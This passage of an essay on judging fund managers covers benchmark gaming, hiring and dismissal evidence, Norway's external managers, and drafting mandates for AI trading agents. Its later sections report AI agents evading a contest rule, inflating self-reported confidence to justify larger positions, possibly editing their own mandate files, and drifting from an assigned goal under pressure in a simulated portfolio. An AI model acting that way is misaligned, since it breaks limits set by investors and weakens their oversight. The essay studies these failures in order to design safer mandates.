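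A manager who copies an index other than the declared benchmark would pass a test for closet indexing, because the fund would have a high active share. In about half of the mismatches that Cremers and colleagues found, the declared benchmark and the better-matching index differed by more than 80%, so a fund that copied the better match exactly would have had an active share above 80% against its declared benchmark. An owner should therefore calculate active share against several plausible indexes.

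Bond funds have a similar problem. *Credit Where It's Not Due* reports that active bond funds beat their declared benchmarks by 3% over 36 months, and that their choice of benchmark explains the whole gain. They underperformed better-matched benchmarks.

### Changing the benchmark after the results are in

A US mutual fund can also change its benchmark and compare its past returns with the new index. It has to disclose the old index for only a year. In *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kevin Mullally and Andrea Rossi report that 1,050 of the 2,870 funds they studied changed benchmarks at least once between 2006 and 2018. Those funds averaged 2.27 changes each.

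The new indexes tended to have lower past returns than the ones the funds already used, by 0.83% over one year, 2.39% over five and 4.81% over ten. Suppose a fund returned 50% over five years while its index returned 52%. If the fund replaces that index with one that returned 49.6%, its shortfall of 2 points becomes a lead of 0.4 points, although investors earned the same amount.

Funds with poor results, high fees or sales through brokers were more likely to change their benchmarks. Over the next five years, funds that did so attracted $70 million more than those that did not. They also continued to underperform their peers, according to the published paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (2025).

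Not every benchmark change is an attempt to mislead. Chen, Evans and Sun (2025), in *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, found that funds with mismatched benchmarks held 45% of assets in 2008 but 27% in 2020, mainly because specialised funds switched to indexes that matched their style. They attribute this to competition and better-informed investors, among other influences. Alpha Architect's summary of an earlier version of the paper, *Self-Declared Benchmarks and Fund Manager Intent* (2024), gives the sample as 3,706 funds and 662 benchmark changes.

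The two studies must count changes differently, since Mullally and Rossi's figures imply about 2,400 changes among fewer funds. Both conclusions can be true, because some funds might correct a bad benchmark while others look for one that is easier to beat, and a fund might correct its benchmark only when doing so improves its record. In an earlier version of Mullally and Rossi's study, summarised by Swedroe, 454 of the 766 indexes that funds added did not match the fund's style, while about 40% did.

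Mullally and Rossi want regulators to make funds compare each year's return with the benchmark they declared at the time. A fund could still adopt a better index, but only for future results, as CFA Institute already advises asset owners to do. A pension fund can write the same rule into its mandate. The Japanese firm could then propose a new index but not use it to improve its past record.

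## Judging results and deciding whom to keep

An owner that measures a manager against a fair benchmark, declared in advance, still has to decide whether the results show skill or luck. The usual test divides the average excess return by its standard error, which is the tracking error divided by the square root of the number of years. This gives

t = information ratio × √years

A manager with no skill has about one chance in 44 of reaching a t-statistic of 2, so researchers usually treat that result as reasonable evidence of skill. Suppose the Japanese firm beats its index by an average of 2 points a year with a tracking error of 4 points. Its information ratio is 0.5, and it needs 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. If it beats the index by 1 point a year, the ratio is 0.25 and it needs 64 years.

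| True information ratio | Years to an expected t of 2 | Chance of trailing the benchmark over 3 years | Chance of trailing it over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 19% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 64 | 33% | 21% |
| 0 | Never | 50% | 50% |

Even these periods are optimistic. A firm with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of reaching a t of 2 after 16 years, because luck is as likely to have lowered its results as to have raised them.

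Measuring returns every month doesn't speed this up. The average monthly gain is a twelfth of the annual one, while monthly volatility is 1/√12 of the annual figure, so twelve monthly results give the same t-statistic as one annual result. More frequent data improve the estimate of tracking error but barely improve the estimate of the average gain.

Owners usually decide on much shorter records. Suppose 20 firms out of 100 have a true ratio of 0.5 and the other 80 have no skill. The pension fund shortlists firms with a t of at least 1 over three years. With a tracking error of 4 points, that means beating the index by about 2.3 points a year. On average, 9 skilled firms and 13 unskilled ones will pass. If the fund later dismisses every firm that trails the index over three years, it will lose about a fifth of the skilled firms and keep half of the unskilled ones.

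### What happened after owners hired and dismissed managers

*The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) covers 3,400 US plan sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Plan sponsors are the organisations behind pension plans, endowments and similar funds. These sponsors hired managers after large positive excess returns, but the returns did not continue after hiring. They dismissed managers for various reasons, including poor results. After dismissal, the managers' excess returns were typically indistinguishable from zero and in some cases positive.

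LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* gives cumulative three-year excess returns from a May 2006 draft of the study.

| Decision | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Hired for US shares | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Hired for international shares | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| Dismissed for poor returns | No statistically significant shortfall | 4.3% |

International shares are an exception, since much of the earlier success continued. Large sponsors also did better than average, earning excess returns of 3.2% in the three years after hiring.

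Goyal and Wahal also matched dismissed managers with their replacements to see what would have happened if the sponsor had made no change. In the draft's 660 matched decisions, sponsors would have earned more on average by keeping the old manager. In the published paper, they conclude more cautiously that the dismissed managers would have done no differently from the new ones.

Even on the published result, the sponsors gained nothing to offset the cost of switching. The draft put that cost at perhaps 1% to 2% of the money moved, while a consultant quoted in Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase* estimated 2% to 5%. At 1% to 5%, switching the Japanese mandate would cost $5 million to $25 million. A new firm that beat the old one by 1 percentage point a year would take one to five years to earn that back.

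Institutional Investor also describes a study by Scott Stewart and three colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. Using data from 1985 to 2000, they found that the previous year's top-performing managers took in almost twice as much new money as the poor performers, then trailed them by 1.9 percentage points a year over the next three years.

Owners may still have reason to dismiss a manager. The comparison with the dismissed manager leaves out how the threat of dismissal affects other managers, and Wahal told the magazine that dismissals can make them less complacent. If owners stopped dismissing managers, the ones they kept might do less work.

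*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) compared the managers that sponsors hired with those they could have hired instead. It covered 5,245 decisions by 1,336 US sponsors between 2002 and 2017. The alternatives in each case were the other firms that offered the same kind of investment in the same year, usually about a hundred. Over the three years after hiring, the chosen managers' excess returns were a total of 0.93 percentage points lower than the alternatives', or about $4.7 million on a $500 million mandate. Public pension plans accounted for the whole shortfall. Other sponsors' choices did about as well as the alternatives.

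Personal connections affected who won mandates. A manager whose staff had ties to the sponsor's was 18% more likely to be hired, and one with strong ties was 69% more likely. By comparison, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised the chances by 29%. Goyal and colleagues found that connected managers did not go on to earn higher returns or charge lower fees, which suggests that connections did not give sponsors better information about firms. Connections mattered most when a sponsor hired a small firm for the first time, which is when sponsors have the least other information.

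### Whether consultants choose better

Many owners rely on investment consultants to shortlist managers. *Picking winners* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) uses annual surveys from 1999 to 2011 in which an average of 29 consultants named the managers of US shares they recommended. By 2011, the consultants in the survey had about 90% of the world market for such advice.

The consultants' recommendations depended more on "soft" factors, such as a capable portfolio manager and a consistent philosophy, than on past performance. Moving from the bottom to the top of the rankings on past performance brought a fund only about half an extra recommendation, while the same move on soft factors brought about six. Better service, including more useful reports, brought 1.2.

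Clients acted on the consultants' advice. A fund grew by about $0.8 billion within a year when a third of the consultants added it to their recommended lists. But when Jenkinson and colleagues gave every fund equal weight, the recommended funds returned 1 percentage point a year less than the others. The difference was not statistically significant when they weighted funds by size.

Fund size seems to explain the shortfall. Recommended funds averaged $4 billion and funds without a recommendation $0.8 billion, and larger funds tended to do worse. Consultants may have had little choice but to recommend larger funds, since a small fund might not be able to take a large client's money. After allowing for size, the researchers still found no sign that the recommendations added value. CFA Institute's *Picking Winners* (2017), a summary of the published version, reports the same conclusion.

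The surveys show only how many consultants recommended each fund, so a few consultants may have been good at picking funds. Clients would struggle to identify them, because consultants do not publish their past recommendations. Some consultants advertise the value they claim to have added. *Virtual reality* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) checked such claims against non-public data from consultants and the UK regulator and found no evidence for them.

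Jenkinson and his co-authors suggest that clients may be paying for reassurance, or for someone to share the blame if a manager does badly. Either would be useful to a pension fund's trustees, even if it didn't increase members' pensions.

### Evidence that the average manager adds value

These studies test whether owners can tell good managers from bad ones. Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse (2019), in *Asset managers*, instead examined how well institutions' managers did as a group. They used a large consulting firm's data on 23,883 funds from 3,403 firms, which together held an average of $18 trillion from 2000 to 2012.

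The average fund beat the benchmark for its strategy by 0.88 percentage points a year before fees and 0.44 points after fees, which is $2.2 million a year on a $500 million investment. Larger clients kept more of the gain, partly because they paid lower fees. The result before fees has a t-statistic of 3.35 after only 13 years, which few individual managers could achieve. Pooling thousands of funds averages out much of their individual luck, so researchers can learn that managers add value on average long before an owner can learn which ones do.

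The data have gaps because managers report to the consultant voluntarily and leave out some specialised accounts. The researchers removed two common sources of bias by keeping funds that had closed and discarding returns from before a fund joined the database.

It is harder to say how much of the gain counts as skill. Gerakos and colleagues mimicked each fund with a mix of market indices and found that the funds did not beat these mixes. The managers' advantage came from favouring broad kinds of investment that did well and that the strategy's benchmark did not fully reflect. A sceptic could say that the benchmarks were too easy, as they were for many of the mutual funds with mismatched indexes. But the researchers also tested portfolios that institutions could have built from index funds and institutional mutual funds available at the time, and these would not have earned a higher return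 per unit of risk than the managers did.

Managers can beat their benchmarks on average even when owners have a poor record of hiring and dismissing them. If managers beat their benchmarks by an average of 0.4 points after fees, an owner who picks among them at random can expect to beat the benchmarks by 0.4 points. An owner who keeps switching to last year's winners can expect the same, minus the cost of switching. The consultants' data show a similar pattern: before fees, and after an adjustment for three common sources of return, recommended funds earned an extra 1.14% a year and the others an extra 2%.

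### The record of Norway's external managers

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has had better results than most of the owners in these studies. It reports that its external managers beat the market after costs in 25 of 28 years, by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year, and added NOK 93 billion to the fund. If each year were a coin toss, at least 25 wins in 28 would happen about once in 73,000 tries.

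But Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) is assessing itself, and its counts disagree. Its 2020 history of external management lists four losing years after fees by the end of 2018: 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2016. The newer figure allows only three in all 28 years, so the two must measure results differently. The older count is still impressive, since the chance of at least 16 wins in 20 years would be about 1 in 170 if each year were a coin toss.

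The choice of benchmark matters too. According to the history, the environmental mandates beat their benchmarks by 2.1 percentage points a year after fees. Using NBIM's data, IPE reports that the fund's environmental investments returned 4.5% a year over about eight years, while an MSCI index of environmental companies returned 7.3%. The two comparisons may cover somewhat different portfolios and periods, but an owner could judge the investments a success from the first and a failure from the second.

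Early luck may also have helped the programme survive. Yngve Slyngstad, who ran it for its first decade, writes that the first mandates had to do well fairly soon for the strategy to continue. They beat their benchmarks by 3.6 percentage points a year before fees in 1999–2003. A fund whose first managers did badly might have dropped the strategy, and would then have no 20-year record to publish.

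A Norwegian government review of the whole fund (2025) offers some outside support, calling the selection of individual securities a clear success. But it does not confirm the figure for external managers, because it covers internal and external managers together.

The results also varied widely by type of mandate. From 1999 to 2018, managers in emerging markets beat their benchmarks by 3.5 percentage points a year after fees. Managers of small companies in developed markets, the Japanese firm's field, only matched theirs, and managers who specialised in one industry trailed theirs by 0.2 points. NBIM suggests that better research pays off more in emerging markets, where prices are less efficient and local knowledge counts for more.

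### What NBIM examines besides returns

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) relies mainly on evidence that is available sooner than returns. It asks each applicant for its latest available portfolio and its portfolios from six months and a year earlier. Firms on the shortlist supply up to three years of quarterly holdings. NBIM looks at whether a manager buys the same shares as its peers at the same time, and whether it trades just after investment banks change their recommendations. Either would suggest that the manager does little research of its own.

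A manager's holdings can also show that it doesn't invest the way it says it does. If a manager claims to look for cheap shares but keeps buying at record prices, NBIM goes back to find out how the manager really makes decisions. A few months of trades can reveal such a mismatch, but they can't prove that a manager has skill, even if they fit its stated method.

NBIM's staff visit managers at their offices. In 2018 they held 452 meetings, about half with firms NBIM had not hired, and 13 of the follow-up meetings led to a new mandate. They interview portfolio managers, analysts and traders separately and check whether their descriptions of the process agree. They also ask how the firm pays its staff, who has left and who has the final say on a purchase.

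A new manager starts with a relatively small amount, and NBIM adds money as its confidence in the manager grows. NBIM can see every trade from the start, and its trade monitor combines each purchase or sale with the dates when the manager met the company and when banks changed their recommendations.

Some of the problems NBIM looks for would barely show up in returns. It compared the portfolios its managers ran for it with their retail funds, questioned the managers, and dismissed three that had bought or sold shares for other clients before trading for the Norwegian fund. The practice might cost a client only a few tenths of a percentage point a year, so an owner could take decades to notice it in the results.

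NBIM can end a mandate on the day it decides to, even without a replacement ready, because the assets are already in Norges Bank's name. It takes over the whole portfolio and does any selling itself, since it cannot be sure that a dismissed manager will look after its interests.

By the end of 2025, NBIM had funded 383 mandates and ended 275, an average of about ten a year. Most of the managers it dismissed in the first 20 years had beaten their benchmarks. Measured by assets, 37% of the terminations in that period were due to changes in NBIM's own strategy, and another 27% to changes affecting the portfolio manager, such as a move to another firm or wider duties. NBIM ended one mandate after two weeks because the portfolio manager had left. Its quickest conclusion that it had chosen the wrong manager took nine months. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic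 of only 0.43 by then, so returns alone could hardly have justified the decision.

Looking beyond past returns does not guarantee better choices, since the consultants in the surveys also did this and their recommendations added no value. Unlike most consultants' clients, NBIM can watch a live portfolio every day and move money as soon as its view changes. But no study has separated the effect of these methods from that of investing in markets where active managers tend to do well.

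### How much came from choosing managers

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) expected an information ratio of 0.25 when it began hiring active managers. It reports a ratio of 0.86 for all the mandates combined from 1999 to 2018 and divides it into five parts. The last column shows the result of applying the formula for t to the running total of these parts.

| Source | Contribution | Running total | Years to an expected t of 2 |
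|---|---|---|---|
| Average mandate | 0.22 | 0.22 | 83 |
| Keeping successful managers longer | 0.10 | 0.32 | 39 |
| Giving more money to managers who later did better | 0.09 | 0.41 | 24 |
| Diversification within each strategy | 0.23 | 0.64 | 10 |
| Diversification across strategies | 0.22 | 0.86 | 5 |

Diversification supplied 0.45, slightly more than half. Suppose four managers each beat their benchmarks by an average of 1 point with a tracking error of 4 points, and their results are unrelated. Together they average 1 point, but their combined tracking error is 2 points, so the information ratio doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The results of NBIM's managers were only partly unrelated. Their excess returns were somewhat correlated within a strategy and less so across strategies. The correlation between excess returns in emerging markets and in small companies was −0.1.

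The combined portfolio of several active managers can also recreate the index, so NBIM checks for this before adding another manager. In countries where it went from one manager to two, the average overlap with the benchmark rose only from 43% to 48%.

Keeping successful managers longer and giving better ones more money are the two parts that depend most directly on oversight after hiring. Together they add up to 0.19, almost as much as the 0.22 from the average mandate. NBIM concludes that much of the value came from work after hiring and from the way it combined managers. This is plausible, because NBIM learns far more about a manager once it can see the trades.

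The 0.10 for keeping successful managers longer may be too generous. Suppose an owner hires 100 managers with no skill, each with an even chance of finishing any year 3 points ahead or 3 points behind. It dismisses the 50 who trail in the first year and keeps the other 50 for another year. The average result is −0.75 points a year if every mandate counts equally, and zero if every year counts equally. The owner seems to have gained 0.75 points by keeping the successful managers longer, although its dismissals achieved nothing.

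The same effect could account for part of NBIM's 0.10, depending on how NBIM calculated it. The effect is probably smaller than in the example, since most of the managers NBIM dismissed were ahead of their benchmarks. The 0.09 from allocation is less open to this objection because it depends on how managers performed after they received more money.

A pension fund with one Japanese firm forgoes the benefit of diversifying among managers. It could divide the $500 million among four firms with different methods, though it would probably pay higher fees and would have to monitor all four. If each had a ratio of 0.25 and their results were unrelated, the group would need 16 years to reach an expected t of 2, instead of 64 for a single firm. The fund would learn sooner whether hiring active managers was worthwhile, but it would still need to study their trades and visit their offices to decide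 which of the four to keep.

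## Writing a mandate for an AI system

If the pension fund replaced the Japanese firm with an AI agent, it would still have to write down an objective, a benchmark and limits. It would also have to settle matters that a contract with a firm can leave to common sense, such as what to do when two instructions conflict. Investors have begun to write such documents, which range from an investment policy for a team of agents to a few lines of plain English from a broker's customer.

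### An investment policy statement for 44 agents

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system in which 44 AI agents do the work of a fund's investment staff. Each agent combines a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with written instructions and ordinary programs that do the arithmetic. People write the investment policy statement, and the agents carry out the analysis within its terms.

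One agent judges the state of the economy. Others each forecast the return on one asset class, and another estimates how the classes move together. Then 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method, review two rival portfolios and vote. Finally, a "chief investment officer" agent combines the portfolios and writes a memo for the board.

The policy statement contains hard limits, which the agents may not breach, and soft targets, which they may miss if that better serves the policy's overall objective. The agents must report and explain any missed target. A trial run in March 2026 produced these results.

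| Term | Requirement | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset universe | 18 liquid asset classes | Hard | Met |
| Tracking error against 60% shares, 40% bonds | At most 6 points | Hard | 2.41 points |
| Return | 3 to 4 points above inflation | Soft | 6.87% expected, before inflation |
| Volatility | 8% to 12% | Soft | 7.54% |
| Largest loss from a peak | 25% | Soft | 25.6% in a simulation of 1996–2026 |

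A risk agent flagged that volatility was below its band. The chief investment officer agent accepted the low volatility instead of adding riskier assets to get back into the band, because it judged that the economy was late in its cycle. The explanation went into the memo for the investment committee to discuss.

Meeting either of the two missed targets would have meant missing the other by more. Moving cash into the other assets until volatility reached 8% would have raised the simulated loss to about 27%. Moving enough into cash to bring the loss down to 25% would have cut volatility to about 7.4%. With this mix of assets, someone had to decide which target mattered more. That depends on how large a loss the owner can bear, which is a good reason to leave the decision to people.

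That safeguard works only if the committee reads the memo critically. Ang and colleagues warn that the committee may approve whatever the agents propose, and suggest requiring it to record a response to each deviation.

The policy statement also leaves a lot to the agents' judgement. Different methods gave estimates of the expected return on US growth shares ranging from 3.2% to 13.3%. The agent responsible chose 6.2%, and the only hard rule was that its answer had to fall within that range.

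The chief investment officer agent had seven ways to combine the 21 portfolios and chose one that favours portfolios close to the average of them all. The method the agents had ranked 19th received the largest weight, 11.1%, while the one they had ranked first received 3.1%. Ang and colleagues defend this choice as the cautious one when return forecasts are unreliable.

Agreement among agents is weak evidence if they share the same faults. Suppose 21 forecasts each have an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging them cuts the standard deviation to 0.44 points if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 1.45 points if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Ang and colleagues consider shared errors the risk most likely to worry a human chief investment officer, and they suggest using models from several companies.

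Another agent compares past forecasts with results and rewrites the other agents' code and instructions. A person must approve the larger changes. The agent cannot edit the policy statement or the instructions for complying with it. A human firm cannot amend its mandate alone either, but an AI agent may be able to edit the file that contains its mandate, so the owner has to block the agent from editing that file.

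Ang and colleagues stress that the run is not evidence of performance. Language models have learned from historical data, so testing them on past markets is unreliable. The benchmark would have lost 34.3% in the same simulation, but it held 60% in shares, while the agents' portfolio held only 44.9%. All three authors co-founded Altbridge, and Ang also co-founded Tau Balance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

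### When the manager instructs the AI

A private investor usually has a wealth manager, who may use an AI system. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) treats this as two delegations. The manager is the investor's agent and the AI's principal, much as Norges Bank answers to the finance ministry and writes mandates for others.

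In this model, the AI has no interests of its own and picks the best option under the instructions it receives. Those instructions can still be flawed, because the client may not tell the manager everything and the manager may pass on an incomplete or wrong version of what the client said.

Suppose an entrepreneur who has sold a business wants to invest €4 million and may have to make a large payment within a year. One portfolio keeps €1.2 million in liquid assets and another keeps €2 million. The first suits the entrepreneur better if the payment is €0.2 million, but only the second is safe if it is €1.8 million. If nobody tells the AI the amount, it has to ask, because it has the same information in both cases and no amount of computing power will let it make the best choice in both.

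Kurz and colleagues also propose writing the manager's interests into the AI's objective:

score = λ × client's value + (1 − λ) × manager's value

Here λ is the weight on the client, between 0 and 1. The AI first discards every option that breaks the law or the mandate. It then discards any option that leaves either party worse off than a reference service would, and picks the remaining option with the highest score.

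A client might reasonably object to a manager whose software pursues the manager's own profit. Kurz and colleagues reply that the manager's interests affect the service anyway, for instance through the options the manager chooses to offer. Writing those interests down lets a reviewer see how they are traded off against the client's.

The weight can mislead the reviewer, because a unit of client value and a unit of manager value can represent different amounts of money. In the simulation, one unit of client value was 10% of the client's initial wealth, while one unit of manager value was mostly net income equal to 1% of that wealth. Even with a weight of λ = 0.90 on the client's value, an extra euro for the manager counted as much as €1.11 for the client (10 × 0.10 / 0.90).

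The simulation had four invented clients, each with two versions of a future liability, so the AI made eight decisions. The next table compares the AI's choice with the best permitted option for each client. The figures were the same for both versions of a client's liability.

| Client | λ | What €1 for the manager counts as | Client gives up | Manager gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has sold a business | 0.95 | €0.53 | €0 | €0 |
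| Is drawing a retirement income | 0.90 | €1.11 | €1,190 | €3,062 |
| Owes money in another currency | 0.85 | €1.76 | €2,264 | €10,381 |
| Has concentrated holdings | 0.98 | €0.20 | €1,178 | €6,656 |

These losses come from the declared weights, even though the instructions contain no mistake. For three of the clients, the AI chose the same portfolio as the client-best option but a higher level of service. Kurz and colleagues propose a review rule that would require the manager to revise the policy or show that the client gained something the calculation left out.

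The researchers then put faults into the instructions. Leaving out the client's liability led to two choices that broke the original liquidity requirement. Leaving out the manager's hourly costs and limited staff time led to two choices that needed more supervision than the manager could provide. Changing λ to 0.35 altered four choices.

The program correctly maximised the objective it was given every time, so the specification was at fault in all eight cases. The wrong weight would be the hardest fault to catch, because all four altered choices still met every limit in the original mandate.

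A correct specification did not protect clients from a bad forecast either. Kurz and colleagues tested choices based on December 2021 data against the exchange rates and bond yields of 2022, keeping their invented returns for growth assets. Five-year yields rose by almost 3 percentage points, about twice the increase in the worst scenario. On average, clients ended up €77,967 worse off than with the reference service, which held cash. The manager earned €8,816 more because the manager's income did not depend on the market.

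In 96 runs with three styles of instruction, language models followed the specification and reached the right decision every time. But they had a calculator that showed the outcome of every option, and the system checked each recommendation before issuing it.

In an earlier test with written case files, a single agent got 30 of 42 cases right and a team of agents got 22. The errors occurred mostly because the agents used up their calculator calls. After the researchers revised the interface, both got all 42 right, but the team cost 2.6 times as much as the single agent. An ordinary program had got all 42 right from the start. Each calculation in the revised test had only one acceptable answer, so the result does not show whether a team like Ang's helps with more open-ended decisions.

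### Language models trading real money

In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, language models had to find their own trades. Six of them received $10,000 each for a first season that ended on 3 November 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes what was in effect a mandate:

- The goal was to maximise profit, with no benchmark.
- The models could bet on the prices of six cryptocurrencies rising or falling.
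- They received prices and other market data but no news, and made a decision every two or three minutes.
- Each trade needed a planned exit, and no person intervened.

Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the leverage limit as 20 times, which left room for large risks. With $10,259 in its account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at a price of $108,026 per bitcoin, a position worth about $67,000. If bitcoin had fallen 5%, the account would have lost about a third of its value.

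The model had set an automatic sale 1.5% below the purchase price, which would normally have limited the loss to about $1,000. The trade made about $1,800 before fees in under 16 hours. The Japanese mandate's 4% cap on each holding would have limited the position to about $410.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from Nof1's founder. Sina reports different figures for the four losing models.

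| Model | Change, from ForkLog's balances | Change, according to Sina |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42% | −31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −46% | −57% |
| Grok 4 | −58% | −45% |
| GPT-5 | −59% | −63% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* also puts the largest loss at 63%. On either set of figures, the six models together lost 28% to 30% of their money.

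A second contest began on 20 November 2025, with eight models trading tokens linked to US technology shares. Each model had $10,000 in each of the contest's four versions: a baseline, one with strict limits on losses, one that showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one that allowed high leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the 32 accounts lost about a third of their money overall and only six made a profit.

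Qwen made 43 trades in the first season, according to Sina, but 1,418 in the version that showed rivals' results. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades under the same instructions and gained 35%, the best result. An owner who expected Qwen to keep trading infrequently would have been wrong.

None of this is good evidence of trading skill. By the formula for t, even a trader with an excellent information ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of only about 0.2 after 17 days. The models also date from late 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones. A survey of 11 such contests, cited by ThinkAdvisor, found that the median model made money in only two. But these contests give models less research and worse execution than a good hedge fund would.

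The contests are more useful as evidence about how to write instructions. Nof1 found the models very sensitive to small changes in wording. When the instructions used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, the models behaved inconsistently until Nof1 clarified the terms. Several models read a list of prices in the wrong order even though a note explained the order.

Solving one problem could also create another. In early trials, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results. Nof1 then encouraged fewer, larger trades, introduced leverage and tied the size of each position to the model's own confidence score. But those scores seemed unrelated to performance, so a model could justify a larger position just by reporting more confidence. Qwen reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions. One test model also evaded a rule against repeatedly doing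 nothing.

### Approval and responsibility

Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, said in a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished in May 2026 that simply giving a language model money and letting it trade was not yet realistic. That September, the US broker Robinhood began offering trading agents to about 29 million customers. According to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford shares, or to check the market every morning and trade under certain conditions.

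Some of the protections resemble those in a human mandate. The agent has a separate account, and the customer can limit the size of its trades. Customers can also approve each order, but they bear the losses whether or not they do. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that approval is the default and that customers can turn it off, whereas Roberts describes it as opt-in.

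A limit on the size of each trade does not limit how much an agent trades in total. Suppose an agent has $5,000 and a limit of $500 per trade. If it makes 200 trades a day at the limit, it trades $100,000 a day. If each trade costs 0.05% of its value, the agent would spend $50 a day on trading costs, or 1% of the account.

Approving every order would not be practical at that pace. More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had already opened accounts for their own agents, and Roberts reports that agents were transacting almost 30 million times a day. If most of those transactions came from these accounts, each account would average roughly 200 a day, more than most people could review carefully.

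Legal responsibility for an agent's mistakes is unclear, according to Roberts. Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent is not giving financial advice.

European rules are clearer when a firm does give advice or manage a portfolio. Kurz and colleagues describe the rules as of September 2026. An EU firm remains responsible for checking that an investment suits the client even if software does the checking, and it may not recommend anything without the necessary information. ESMA guidance from 2022 also covers how firms document, test and approve algorithms and control changes to them.

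If a firm does not have enough information to assess suitability, Swiss law requires it to warn the client that it cannot do so. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, issued guidance in 2024 on testing and monitoring AI and on who is responsible for it.

A firm under the EU rules therefore cannot escape responsibility for an unsuitable recommendation by blaming its AI. But these rules mostly predate trading agents for ordinary customers, and the firm still has to define how far an agent's authority extends, most naturally in the mandate.

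### A worked mandate

Suppose the pension fund gives an AI agent $5 million to invest in small Japanese companies, as a trial alongside the human firm. The mandate might look like this.

| Clause | Terms | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objective | Beat the benchmark after all costs, over five-year periods | Copied |
| 2. Benchmark | The index of 1,000 small Japanese companies, including dividends | Copied |
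| 3. Permitted investments | Shares listed in Japan, plus up to 5% in cash; no borrowing | Copied |
| 4. Hard limits | No company above 4%; expected tracking error of at most 6 points | Copied |
| 5. Soft targets | Expected tracking error of at least 2 points; turnover below 100% a year; the agent explains any miss within a day | Adapted |
| 6. Orders | At most 20 a day; separate software rejects any order that breaks clause 3 or 4 | Added |
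| 7. Definitions | One name, formula and data source for each term | Adapted |
| 8. Gaps and conflicts | If information is missing or instructions conflict, the agent stops trading and asks | Added |
| 9. Approval | A named employee approves trades above a total of $50,000 in one company in a week, and records why | Adapted |
| 10. Custody | The assets stay in the pension fund's name, and the agent cannot withdraw money | Copied |
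| 11. Changes | The agent cannot edit the mandate, the checking software or its records; the fund approves every change of model or instructions | Added |
| 12. Reporting | Holdings every day; a permanent record of instructions, answers and model versions | Adapted |
| 13. Payment | Computing charges of at most $10,000 a year; no performance fee | Adapted |
| 14. Ending | The fund can cut off the agent at any time, and its staff take over the portfolio | Copied |

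Suppose the agent has $160,000 in one company, or 3.2% of the portfolio. If it tries to buy another $60,000, the software rejects the order because the holding would reach 4.4%, which is over the limit. It can buy $30,000 without approval. If it has $100,000 in another company and places three orders of $20,000 in a week, the third needs approval because it brings the week's total above $50,000. Without the weekly total, the agent could avoid approval by splitting a large trade into small ones.

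The pension fund needs the software in clause 6 to block orders that would break the 4% cap, because the fund cannot recover losses from the AI agent. The agent has no money of its own, and its supplier may refuse to accept liability. If the Japanese firm breaks the cap, the fund can claim damages from it.

Clause 8 follows from the case of the entrepreneur's unknown payment. It also limits the damage from a badly written mandate, but only if the agent recognises the gap or conflict. The portfolio may need attention while the agent stops and waits for an answer, so the fund should name someone who can reply quickly.

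Clause 11's rule on changing models has a human parallel, since an owner may end a mandate when the portfolio manager leaves. An AI supplier can replace or retire a model, and the new one may trade very differently under the same instructions. The old model's results would then be of little use in predicting the new one's.

Clause 13 drops the performance fee because the agent has no use for the money. But the supplier still has a financial interest. Robinhood plans to charge customers for the computing their agents use, so more activity means a higher bill. The cap limits that cost to 0.2% of the portfolio.

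The pension fund also has to include its own needs in the mandate. If it will need $1 million of this money in June to pay pensions but leaves that out, the agent could comply with all 14 clauses and still hold shares that take weeks to sell.

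## Testing AI agents for the same failures

Most clauses in the worked mandate for an AI agent come from contracts designed for people. Those clauses are useful if AI agents drift, game their measures and break limits as fund managers sometimes do. Researchers have looked for each of these failures, but few of the experiments involve investing, and some used models that have since been superseded.

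### Drifting from an assigned goal

The nearest counterpart to style drift is an experiment in *Technical Report*, in which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage the portfolio of a simulated trading firm, Apex Capital. Each model had a written goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. It then managed the money for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news stories and emails that favoured the other goal. An investor might complain, for example, that the fund was giving too little weight to profit, but nobody told the agent to change its goal.

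The researchers compared each run with one without such pressure. An agent that put 80% of its available money into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. The highest possible score was 1.

All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Stronger instructions to treat profit as the only goal, spend the whole budget on it and ignore emissions removed most of the drift.

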